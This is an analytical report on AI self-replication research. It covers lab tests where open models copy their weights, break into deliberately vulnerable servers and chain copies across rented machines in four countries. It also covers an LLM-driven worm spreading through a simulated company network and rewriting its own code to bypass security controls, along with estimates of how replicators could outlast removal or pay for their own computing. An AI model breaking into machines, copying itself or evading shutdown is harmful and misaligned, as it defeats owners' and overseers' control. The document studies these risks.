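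A lone agent running a leading model on its own hardware would therefore pay about 30 times as much as a Moonshot customer and leave most of the server's capacity unused. Sharing the server among dozens of agents would lower the cost for each, but all of them would stop if the owner switched it off. Copies of a small model on separate machines avoid that weakness but are less capable.

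## Can open models copy themselves to another machine?

In laboratory tests, open models have copied their weights and harness to a second machine and started a working replica there. In May 2026 one model did this three times in a row, spreading across four machines. But researchers made the task easier in every test. In the early experiments they gave the agent access to the place where the copy would run, and in the later ones they gave it a target that was easy to break into.

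### The Fudan studies

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to report a complete replication, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion), each to start a running copy of itself on the machine it was already using. In ten attempts each, Llama succeeded five times and Qwen nine times, and neither ever refused.

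An attempt counted only if the replica was running, could do everything the original could, and did not need the original to keep running. The researchers used open models because copies of an agent that runs on a closed model would still rely on the developer's servers.

The agents started with a lot of help. Their working folder already held the weights, the harness and the scripts for starting both, and the machine had eight A100 GPUs, enough to run two copies at once. Each agent still had to identify its own components, start a second copy without disturbing the first, and check that the copy replied. This sometimes took more than 30 steps.

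In three of its runs, Llama never found a way to replicate. In one, it did not account for the copy needing its own running model, and in another, it started a dummy server instead of a model. Another agent treated its own model server as a possible obstacle to the copy and shut the server down, which ended the agent's run.

An obvious criticism is that copying files is trivial for a program with full access to them. In the runs counted as successes, the copies also stayed on the original machine. Pan and colleagues had earlier got a copy running on a second computer on their local network, using 4-bit versions of the models, but they give no success rate for that test. The agents also did not have to earn money or find their own computing power, which Kinniment and colleagues include in their definition of autonomous replication.

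Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen, so Qwen's lead may be partly luck.

The result still shows progress. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues' agents could not install a model with six billion parameters on a rented server. By late 2024, open-weight models more than ten times that size were starting copies of themselves without instructions on how to do it. The comparison is rough because the Fudan agents already had their software in place, but it suggests that getting a model running was becoming a much smaller obstacle.

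OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own models failed most replication tasks. The Fudan team attributed the difference to harnesses that did not bring out the models' full ability. The tasks also differed, since OpenAI had asked its models to set up another company's model, Mistral 7B, while the Fudan agents had access to their own start-up scripts.

In their next, much larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models ten attempts each at a harder task. The copy now had to run in a separate container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves much like another machine. The researchers supplied the login details an agent needed to obtain the container. The agent then had to move its files there, find and install missing software, and start the copy. Models with more than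 30 billion parameters had two hours and the rest had 40 minutes. At the end, a tester greeted the replica to see whether it answered.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, according to the paper's abstract and main results, although other passages give the number as nine. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest success rate, at 70%. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 30% of the time. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 7 GB, which many home computers can hold.

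Success depended heavily on general ability, as measured by LiveBench, a broad benchmark. No model with an average score below 39 succeeded. The correlation between score and success rate was 0.69, so the score accounts for about half of the variation between models. Performance also depended on more than size, since Llama 3.3 passed 32% more of the task's milestones than Llama 3.1, which has the same number of parameters.

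Pan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B in a container with essential software missing, and separately in one with too little disk space. The agent installed the missing software in the first test and deleted existing files to make room for itself in the second. The researchers also describe a run in which an agent copied itself when told only to keep the system running through an upgrade. They report these as individual cases, without success rates.

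The 2025 study partly addresses the criticism of the first one, because the agents had to set up a copy in a new environment. But that environment was a container on the same physical server as the original, so the weights never had to cross the internet. The agents also had permission to be there.

### Testing the steps separately

*RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute's benchmark from April 2025, scores each stage of replication separately. This can show which steps are hard for a model, but as Air and colleagues point out, it doesn't test whether a model can do all of them in sequence. The best model in the original tests was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model.

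The rise from 5% to 60% that the UK AI Security Institute later reported covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. Two models had passed 60% by summer 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. These figures are averages over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than the original standard of one success in ten attempts. The institute tested both open and closed models but does not name them, so the figures don't show how well the open ones did.

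The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, in tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying a server. They were worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. Yet weaker models copied themselves quite often in the Fudan experiments, most likely because those agents had all their files and start-up scripts together in one folder.

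A score of 60% on separate tasks also does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An agent that can retry failed steps would do better. But somebody could notice each failure, and the institute's tasks are simplified versions of the real ones.

The UK AI Security Institute concluded that current models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect test score would not show that a model could do so or would try to.

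*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a smaller benchmark, is less informative about whether models can copy their weights. It gave eight models five tasks each, such as duplicating a file or restarting a program on a schedule. The models passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, and the open model GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks. Only one task involved copying anything to a neighbouring container, and in that task the agent copied its code rather than its weights. The containers had about 1 GB of disk space by default, far too little for the weights of a model like GLM-4.5. The overall score is also hard to interpret because it rewards speed and economy as well as success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five.

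### Breaking in as well as copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a Berkeley safety group, tested the whole sequence in 2026. Their agents had no login details for the target, so each had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to take control of the server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the replica. The researchers gave each agent one instruction at the start and did not intervene after that. They counted a run as successful if the replica answered requests.

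In the tests, each of four open models from Alibaba's Qwen family had to copy itself, while closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to install Qwen3.5-122B. The closed models could not copy themselves because their weights are not publicly available, as Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. The closed models' results therefore measure skill at breaking in and installing a model, not whether a closed model can steal its own weights.

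The table gives the results against the first target. The last column counts refusals as failures.

| Model | What it had to copy | Runs refused | Working replicas, refusals excluded | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
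| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |

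Newer models succeeded much more often than older ones. The success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For the two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, it rose only from 0% to 13% between versions.

The smallest open model had the highest success rate of the four, and it ran on a single A100. But it may not be better than Qwen3.5-122B, because the two models used different harnesses and had few runs. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 22% to 47% for the smaller model and 10% to 33% for Qwen3.5-122B.

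Some of these figures depend heavily on whether refusals count as failures. Qwen3.5-122B made 9 working replicas in 124 runs, but it refused to take part in 77 of those runs. Its success rate was therefore 7% across all runs, or 19% across the 47 in which it didn't refuse. The 7% figure describes how often the model, as Alibaba released it, did what these particular instructions asked, while the 19% figure is closer to a measure of capability.

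The higher figure is more relevant for an open model, because whoever runs the model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, refusals in this study were inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% in the third round, and its refusal rate also varied with how the researchers worded the task.

Even a low success rate could be enough for someone who can keep trying. At 19% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 88%. At 7%, the chance is a little over half. On a real network, the attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert the owner, who could then fix the flaw.

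### Where the runs failed

In the first round, Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the server in 30 of the 47 runs that it did not refuse. It was then supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, so that the long record of the break-in would not fill the model's working memory. It did this in only 15 runs. The second agent found the model's files in 12 of them and copied the files in 9, and all nine copies worked.

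Qwen3.6-27B took control of the server in 28 of 48 runs. It copied its weights in 27 of those, but got a working replica running on the new machine in only 16.

The older Claude models show even more clearly that breaking in was not the main obstacle. Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 of its runs but copied the weights in only eight and produced two working replicas. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but only six replicas responded. Almost all of the improvement in Opus 4.6 therefore came in the steps after the break-in.

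These results complicate the criticism of the Fudan studies. Copying a file is easy, but getting a very large model to run on an unfamiliar machine takes a long series of dull steps, and until early 2026 even the best closed models usually failed to complete them. An agent able to hack a server therefore could not necessarily put a copy of a model on it. The servers were deliberately easy to break into, however, so the results do not show that replication is harder than hacking in general.

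This part of the task is likely to keep getting easier. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and did not fine-tune any model for replication. Someone who wanted an agent to replicate could fine-tune the model and build a better harness, which might reduce the memory overflows and timeouts that stopped many runs.

In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it was on. In a smaller number, most often with Opus 4.6, it downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested this. Guarding or deleting the weights on the original machine would not prevent the agent from downloading them.

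### From one machine to the next

A replica that answers requests may still be unable to make another. The researchers first tested this by saving the state of a machine that an agent had set up, then starting a new run from that state against a new target with a different flaw. With refusals excluded, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs in the second round (9%) and 6 of 94 in the third (6%).

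If the three rounds are independent, the chance of a single attempt getting through all three is about 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or one in a thousand. This estimate is pessimistic for the replicator because it allows only one try at each target, but it shows how quickly a chain of copies dies out when most attempts fail. A population of replicas grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one successful copy before somebody shuts it down.

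The researchers also started each of those rounds themselves. In another version of the test, the agent had to launch its successor without help. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16, or 6% in both cases.

In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a second rented machine, in the United States, copied its own weights, harness and instruction there, and started the replica. That replica did the same to a third rented machine, in Finland, and the next replica did the same to a fourth, in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last replica was still working and able to attack another target.

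This shows that an open model can replicate across the internet for several generations without help. But a single demonstration does not show how often such a chain would succeed. The researchers had also rented every machine in advance, made sure each had a large enough GPU, and put a suitable flaw on each of the three targets.

### How realistic the targets were

The targets were easier to attack than most real companies' systems. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests. The flaws were common types, but the applications also stored login details for the server itself, which real web applications rarely do. An agent that broke into a real application would usually have to find another way to reach the rest of the machine.

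The researchers also told the agent which server to attack, so it did not have to find vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs, a task they consider likely to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The replicas also did not have to survive for long against an owner who wanted to remove them.

Outside security experts made similar criticisms. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable, but that its results might look much less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

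Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the agents had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a leading model roaming the internet. For now, he considered replication less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached", but thought the speed of improvement was new.

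Experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. This is a strong objection to a very large model spreading unnoticed, but it is weaker for the small models that did best among the open ones. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer Qwen3.6-27B's 54 GB of weights in a little over seven minutes.

Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy GPUs are normal on machines used for AI. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, compared with an hour or less for one replication. That median may overstate how long a replica would last, because many intruders try to avoid notice, while a replica has to keep an expensive GPU working. Whoever pays for that GPU has a good reason to check what it is doing.

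Watkins's doubts about size also apply less to the smaller systems that researchers have studied since. These include a worm from a team in Toronto and the models in Anthropic's work on household devices, which Nolan describes.

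## Can a model keep spreading on machines it has broken into?

An agent running an open model spread without help for a week in a closed, undefended test network and reached about 60% of the machines. Whether it could do the same on the open internet depends largely on how quickly owners found and removed the copies, which experiments so far have not measured.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research prepared one target for each new copy. Two other studies from 2026 gave agents a network to spread through. The first simulated a company's computers, a few of which had GPUs. The second looked at cheap household devices, which are much more common than GPUs and much slower.

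### A week inside a simulated company

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open model from 2025 that they do not name. They used a quantised version that fits on a single A100 and did not fine-tune it. They released the worm into FakeCorp, an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each of the 15 runs began with one agent on one machine and lasted seven days, with no human help.

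The researchers had planted at least one security flaw on every machine. The flaws were known bugs in old software, weak passwords or careless settings. The agent had no advance information about which machine had which flaw.

The worm in this study differs from older worms mainly in that it works out an attack for each machine it meets. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, for example, reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017, but only those with one particular flaw, so patching that flaw was enough to stop it. If one flaw is patched, the worm in this study can look for another.

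Small models are not good at this by themselves. They lose track of what they have tried, repeat attacks that have already failed and make mistakes in the code they write. Guan and colleagues compensated for these weaknesses with an elaborate harness. It divides an attack into phases, keeps notes outside the model's limited working memory, looks up technical information when the model needs it, and forces the model to drop an approach that isn't working. The model kept making errors when it had to copy the agent to a new machine from scratch, so the harness also includes ready-made tools for this, and the model steps in when they fail.

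The study therefore measured what the model and harness can do together. Anyone can download a model like this one, but the researchers have kept their harness private and left important parts of its design out of the paper.

The table gives the average results per run.

| Stage | Machines (average) | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% | – |
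| Agent gained full control | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| A new agent was running | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but it exploited 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of machines whose flaws the agent had identified. The error is small and doesn't affect the conclusion. The other headline figure, that the worm replicated to 61.8% of the network, is correct.

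The worm's agents identified the right flaw in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of attempts to exploit a flaw worked. In two-thirds of the failed exploits, the agent had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code. The worm still reached most of the network because its agents could keep retrying and nobody was there to notice the failures.

The copies could also make further copies. The 15 runs averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest two reached seven. This is stronger evidence that a chain can continue than the three successive copies in Air and colleagues' demonstration. But the machines were no harder to attack, since they had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection, and every machine could reach every other.

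Several times, an agent rewrote its own code after an attempt failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. Some of these changes got the agent past a security control on the machine. The researchers therefore could not rely on the agents' logs, so they checked from outside whether each machine had an agent running on it. For the same reason, they enforced the network's isolation from outside the virtual machines.

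Guan and colleagues also tested whether the worm could use flaws that its model had never seen in training. They added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and gave the agents access to the published information about those flaws. The agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An agent can therefore be a threat even when its model is older than the flaw, because it can read the details as soon as someone publishes them. An organisation that takes months to install patches would be exposed throughout that time.

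### Borrowed reasoning and free computing

Most machines in a company have no GPU and could not run the worm's model at a useful speed, so the worm installs the model only when it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU. On weaker machines, it installs just the harness, which sends requests to one of the GPU machines and carries out the commands that come back. If one GPU machine is busy or goes offline, the harness switches to another.

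A connected camera can take part in an attack without running a language model. But an agent on such a machine is not a full replica, because it needs a GPU machine elsewhere to answer requests. Only 5 of FakeCorp's 33 machines were designated as having GPUs, so at most 5 of the roughly 20 copies in an average run could have held the model.

In the main experiments by Guan and colleagues, taking over a GPU machine launched extra agents but did not install a model. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so every agent used a shared pool that the researchers had set up. They tested installation separately, on machines with real GPUs attached, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 82%.

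They argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines reached, because a worm that fails to install a model can keep using one it already has. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster, since a real worm might begin with a single GPU and many agents waiting for it. Because the pool was shared, no single run showed the complete cycle, in which a worm seizes a GPU, installs its model and uses that model to seize the next machine. The two experiments together make the cycle look feasible.

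The paper puts the attacker's cost for each new infection at zero, because the owners of the hijacked machines pay for the hardware and electricity. An attacker using a closed model or rented GPUs would normally have to keep paying for them.

The worm's marginal cost is zero, but somebody still has to build the harness and start the worm. Its GPU time is free but limited, and each target takes hundreds of requests to the model. In the tests, the worm needed about five days to reach half of the network, far longer than a worm that replays a fixed attack would take.

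In FakeCorp, the number of infected machines rose at a roughly constant rate, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. If every new agent had spread as fast as the first, the number would have doubled at regular intervals. The small size of the network is probably part of the reason it didn't. Agents reserved their targets to avoid attacking the same machine at once, so extra agents soon had little to do.

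The worm would not survive the loss of all its GPU machines, because the agents on weaker machines could not work without them. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say it would survive the loss of any subset of its machines. GPUs are common in absolute terms (the paper says the two classes it used have shipped in the millions), but most are in data centres, where someone is paying for them and monitoring their performance.

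### Fifteen TV boxes

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator could do without such machines. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for $55 each, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little for a model that could plausibly run an agent, so they split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open model with 26 billion parameters, across all 15.

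A neural network computes its layers in order, so it can be split across machines. Each machine held two layers. The first ran its layers and passed the result to the second, and so on until the last machine produced a token, and then the process repeated for the next token. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 13 GB, or less than 1 GB per machine.

Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one every 2.6 seconds. The researchers had set up the boxes themselves, so the test shows that the hardware can run the model, but not whether an AI system could do the setup.

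TV boxes make sense only for a replicator that can take them over for free and can't get anything better. The 15 boxes cost $825. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6* (Downing, 2026) describes a home-built computer with three used data-centre GPUs that cost $1,042 and ran a 35-billion-parameter model at about 100 tokens a second. That is around 250 times as fast as the boxes for about a quarter more money.

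A replicator running on the TV boxes could take days to copy itself. In Air and colleagues' experiments, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. An A100 running their smaller model at 16 bits could write at most about 67,000 to 133,000 tokens in that time. The TV boxes would need two to four days to write as much, plus the time needed to read the results of each command. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect such a replicator to take days to double in number.

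But a group of TV boxes has to take over 15 more before it can run a second copy of the model. If every box took as much reasoning as the first, filling a new group would take one to two months. A doubling time of days therefore seems to require solving the problem once and reusing the solution on many identical boxes. This is plausible, since manufacturers sell huge numbers of the same cheap device, but the replicator would then behave more like an ordinary worm for most of its spread, using the model mainly when it encountered something unfamiliar.

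Groups are also fragile. When one box goes offline, the group loses that box's two layers and can't produce another token until a spare box with the same layers takes over. As a hypothetical example, if each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together only about 46% of the time. Unplugging any one box would stop its group. 华尔街见闻 says that it would make no difference to the network, which may be true if the network has thousands of groups.

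Internet delays would reduce the system's speed only modestly, because it is already so slow. The 15 boxes in the test were on the same local network. If they were in different homes, with an assumed delay of 50 milliseconds between each pair, the delays would add about three-quarters of a second per token, and speed would fall from 0.39 to about 0.3 tokens a second.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

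The second part of Anthropic's study covers getting a model to run on hardware the agent has never seen. Many of Air and colleagues' runs failed at this step, even though all their targets were similar servers. Household and office devices vary much more, and software that works on one often fails on another for obscure reasons.

A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to install another small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on nine types of hardware, and it got inference running on eight. According to 华尔街见闻, the nine included a Mac, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a Jetson Nano, a small computer for hobbyists. Because the result counts hardware types, it gives little idea of how often a single attempt would work.

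Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when doing them all in a row. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model from Z.AI, could complete the whole sequence. In an isolated network of eight cloud machines standing in for devices, it spread an 8-billion-parameter model to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth.

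That makes 39 machines out of a possible 40, but the researchers had left access to them open, so GLM-5.2 did not have to defeat the machines' security. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions that the tests left out some security steps.

GLM-5.2 also did not copy itself. It ran on a separate server and installed a model a small fraction of its size. Its successor, GLM-5.3, needs a server with eight H100s even at 4 bits, so a model of this kind could not run on the devices it was spreading to. If someone had switched off the server, the spread would presumably have stopped, because the small models left on the devices had not shown they could continue it. Like the closed models' results in Air and colleagues' study, this result measures skill at installing a different model, but GLM-5.2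 did not have to break into the devices first.

Agents wrote down what had gone wrong during installation and passed the notes on to the next generation. According to 华尔街见闻, this raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. Hintze's argument that perfect copies cannot evolve applies to the weights, which stayed the same, but later generations did better because the notes changed. A replicator that spread this way could get better at handling a common device without any training.

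### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predicted that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. They thought small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon after. As of early December, there is still no clear sign that a small model has done it on varied household hardware, or that small models have fallen behind the predicted pace.

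Indirect evidence makes the forecast plausible. If Epoch AI's estimated lag still holds, models that run on one gaming card are now about as good as the best closed models of December 2025 to June 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably about as good as a closed model from that period too, because it came out before August 2026, when SemiAnalysis was already reporting scores for its successor, and open models are some months behind closed ones. However, small models may lag further behind on a task as long as replication.

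One version of Anthropic's forecast had come true before the company made it. In tests that Palisade Research published in May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, completed the whole sequence, including the break-in that Anthropic left out, but it copied itself between similar machines with large GPUs. No one has yet shown that a small model can do this across a mixture of cheap devices and still perform well enough once it is running on them.

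That last condition may be the hardest to meet. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card is too big for a single TV box, so it would have to run across a group of them, at the group's speed. A model that fits on a more powerful household device might have only a few billion parameters. The Ars Technica article *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026) calls the finding "necessarily tempered" because the experiments revealed significant obstacles. Anthropic competes with the companies that publish open models, so independent tests would be valuable.

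### What two million devices would add up to

Anthropic's researchers illustrated the possible scale with Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers. Kimwolf was ordinary malware controlled by people, and no language model ran on the devices. It shows that there are enough insecure devices for someone to take over millions of them.

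According to 华尔街见闻, two million devices in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Together the copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100s. The first figure is right, but the second does not follow from the speed in the test:

2,000,000 ÷ 15 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

Reaching 80,000 would require each group to produce 0.6 tokens a second, or the botnet to have about three million devices. Another possible explanation is that a group can produce more tokens in total by serving several agents. When a group serves a single agent, only one of its 15 boxes is busy at any moment. With several agents, more boxes could work at once and total output would rise, though each agent would still have to wait for its own tokens.

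The comparison with 40 H100s implies that each one produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 26 H100s would produce 52,000 tokens a second. An H100 serving many agents at once could probably produce more than 2,000 tokens a second with a model that uses only about four billion parameters per token, so the botnet may match fewer than 26. At the median rental price Narahari gives, 26 to 40 H100s would cost roughly $64,000 to $99,000 a month.

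This is a small amount of computing for two million hijacked devices, and it is divided among slow groups. H100s can give one agent quick answers, but each agent in the botnet can run only as fast as its group. A task that needs 100,000 tokens in sequence would take about three days, and adding more groups would not shorten this. The botnet could do many simple tasks at once but would be poor at a long, difficult one, such as finding a way into a device that no group had yet infected.

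Using hacked machines would help a replicator because nobody could turn them all off in one place. A cloud company can shut down 40 H100s in minutes once it knows what they are doing, but two million hacked boxes belong to many different people, most of whom don't know that anything is wrong.

### The reproduction number

Whether a replicator spreads or dies out depends on how many working copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number, R. For a replicator,

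R = success rate per attempt × attempts before removal

If R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the replicator dies out, although it may infect many machines first.

In an invented example, each copy tries one new machine a day and succeeds 10% of the time. If owners remove a copy after five days, it makes an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 new copies, so R is 0.5. A hundred copies produce 50, which produce 25, and the total never gets much beyond 200. If owners take 20 days, R is 2, and the hundred copies become 3,200 in the fifth generation. The only difference is how long owners take to remove each copy. Even when R is 2, a line that starts from a single copy would die out nearly one time in five, because the first few copies may be removed before they spread.

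Notes could matter so much because the success rate of a whole attempt is the product of the success rates of its steps. Raising one step from 45% to 84% multiplies R by almost 1.9. A replicator with an R of 0.7, which would die out, would then have an R of 1.3.

The FakeCorp results allow a rough estimate of the first half of the formula. Combining the success rates for exploiting a flaw and starting a copy gives a success rate of about 39% per attempt. The estimate falls to about 32% if the exploitation rate excludes attempts in which the agent had already failed to find the flaw. At either rate, to replace itself, a copy would need about three attempts before it is removed. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate in Air and colleagues' first round also implies about three attempts. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 6% of its third-round runs, so it would need about 17.

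These success rates apply only when every target has a flaw the agent can exploit. On the internet, most machines an agent tried would be protected well enough to keep it out, or would lack the hardware to run a model. If one machine in 50 were suitable (another invented figure), a success rate of one in three would fall to one in 150, and a copy would have to try about 150 machines to replace itself. An agent could rule out many of them quickly, so this would take less than 50 times as long, but it could still take much longer than in the experiments.

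The number of attempts before removal depends in turn on how long a copy survives and how quickly it works, and this is where GPU servers and household devices differ most. An agent on a GPU server might make one attempt an hour, or 240 in the 10 days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion, if it lasted that long. A group of TV boxes that needed two to four days per attempt would have to survive for 6 to 12 days to make three attempts, and for 300 to 600 days to make 150. A TV box might well stay infected for months, because its owner seldom checks it for signs of intrusion, but every box in the group, or a spare for it, would have to last as long as the attempts took.

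### What happens when someone fights back

Nobody tried to remove the copies in either study. Guan and colleagues describe the owner of FakeCorp as a passive observer, and the devices in Anthropic's tests had no owners. The experiments therefore give no information about how long a copy survives, which is needed to determine whether R would be above 1.

They also don't show how many machines on the internet would be suitable, or how long an agent would take to find one. Every machine in FakeCorp had a flaw, which Guan and colleagues say is artificial. Real companies also divide their networks so that a break-in on one machine does not give access to all the rest.

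Some of the differences would favour the replicator. The researchers deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, but an attacker would include one. The internet has far more targets than a network of 33 machines, so a worm would not run out of them after a week. Faulty code caused most of the failed attacks in FakeCorp, and better models would write less of it.

A worm would have to do all of this while people were learning about it. In FakeCorp, an agent that failed against a machine could try again the next day and find it unchanged, but the owner of a real machine might have patched the flaw overnight. Once one company had identified the worm, others could look for the same signs. The success rate per attempt and the time before removal would both fall as the worm became better known, unless its agents adapted faster than the defenders.

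## Could an open model earn enough to pay for its own computing?

In tests with real customers, AI agents have rarely earned enough to cover their computing costs, and open models have earned nothing. In December 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, reported that three leading closed models had run 15 small businesses for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

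A replicating model that could pay to rent computing would not have to hijack servers, whose owners would want them back. A cloud company has little reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time.

### METR's forecasts

In METR's 2024 threat model, a rogue system must get money, hold on to what it acquires, and evade shutdown. In late 2025, METR considered this threat when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed OpenAI model for programming.

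METR estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes, a length known as its time horizon. With rapid growth, METR's worst-case projection was a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for rogue replication, and judged that agents over the next six months were unlikely to acquire, maintain and defend the resources needed for it.

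The forecast's main reason was that police and fraud-prevention teams would be looking for a rogue agent, so it would have to carry out complicated operations very reliably. METR had found that agents do worse in messy real situations than on programming tests. Some could solve coding problems that take a person an hour but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. The forecast ended in spring 2026, so it does not cover December's models.

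METR has since studied agents that work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing, and may have had a reason to do so. Those agents could use their developer's chips for free, whereas an open model on a rented machine has to pay for its computing.

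### The condition for growth

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent that supports itself must have enough expected revenue to cover the cost of running the model, along with tools, servers, transaction fees and the computing it wastes on failed attempts. An agent that only breaks even can keep running, but to replicate it must also save enough to start another copy.

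Suppose a copy earns r dollars an hour after all expenses except computing, and pays c dollars an hour in rent. If a new copy costs K dollars to start, including deposits and failed attempts, then

doubling time ≈ K ÷ (r − c)

One A100, which can run a capable small model, currently rents for $1.50 an hour at the middle of the price range. Suppose each copy earns $3 an hour (r) and starting a new one costs $1,000 (K), both invented figures. Each copy then saves $1.50 an hour and can pay for another after 667 hours, or about 28 days. If the copies pooled their savings, their number would double in about 19 days, because the group could start a new copy as soon as it had $1,000.

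The doubling time depends heavily on the gap between income and rent. If the copy earned $2 an hour, doubling would take 83 days. At $1.60 it would take nearly 14 months, and at $1.50 it would never happen. A copy that earned $3 an hour but had to rent an H100 at the median price of $3.39 would lose $0.39 an hour and eventually run out of money.

Copies also have to last long enough to pay for their replacements. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race in which the agent must start copies faster than others take them down. In the example, the average copy must survive for more than 28 days. If hosting companies closed accounts after 10 days, each copy would save only $360 and the population would shrink.

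### Running a business

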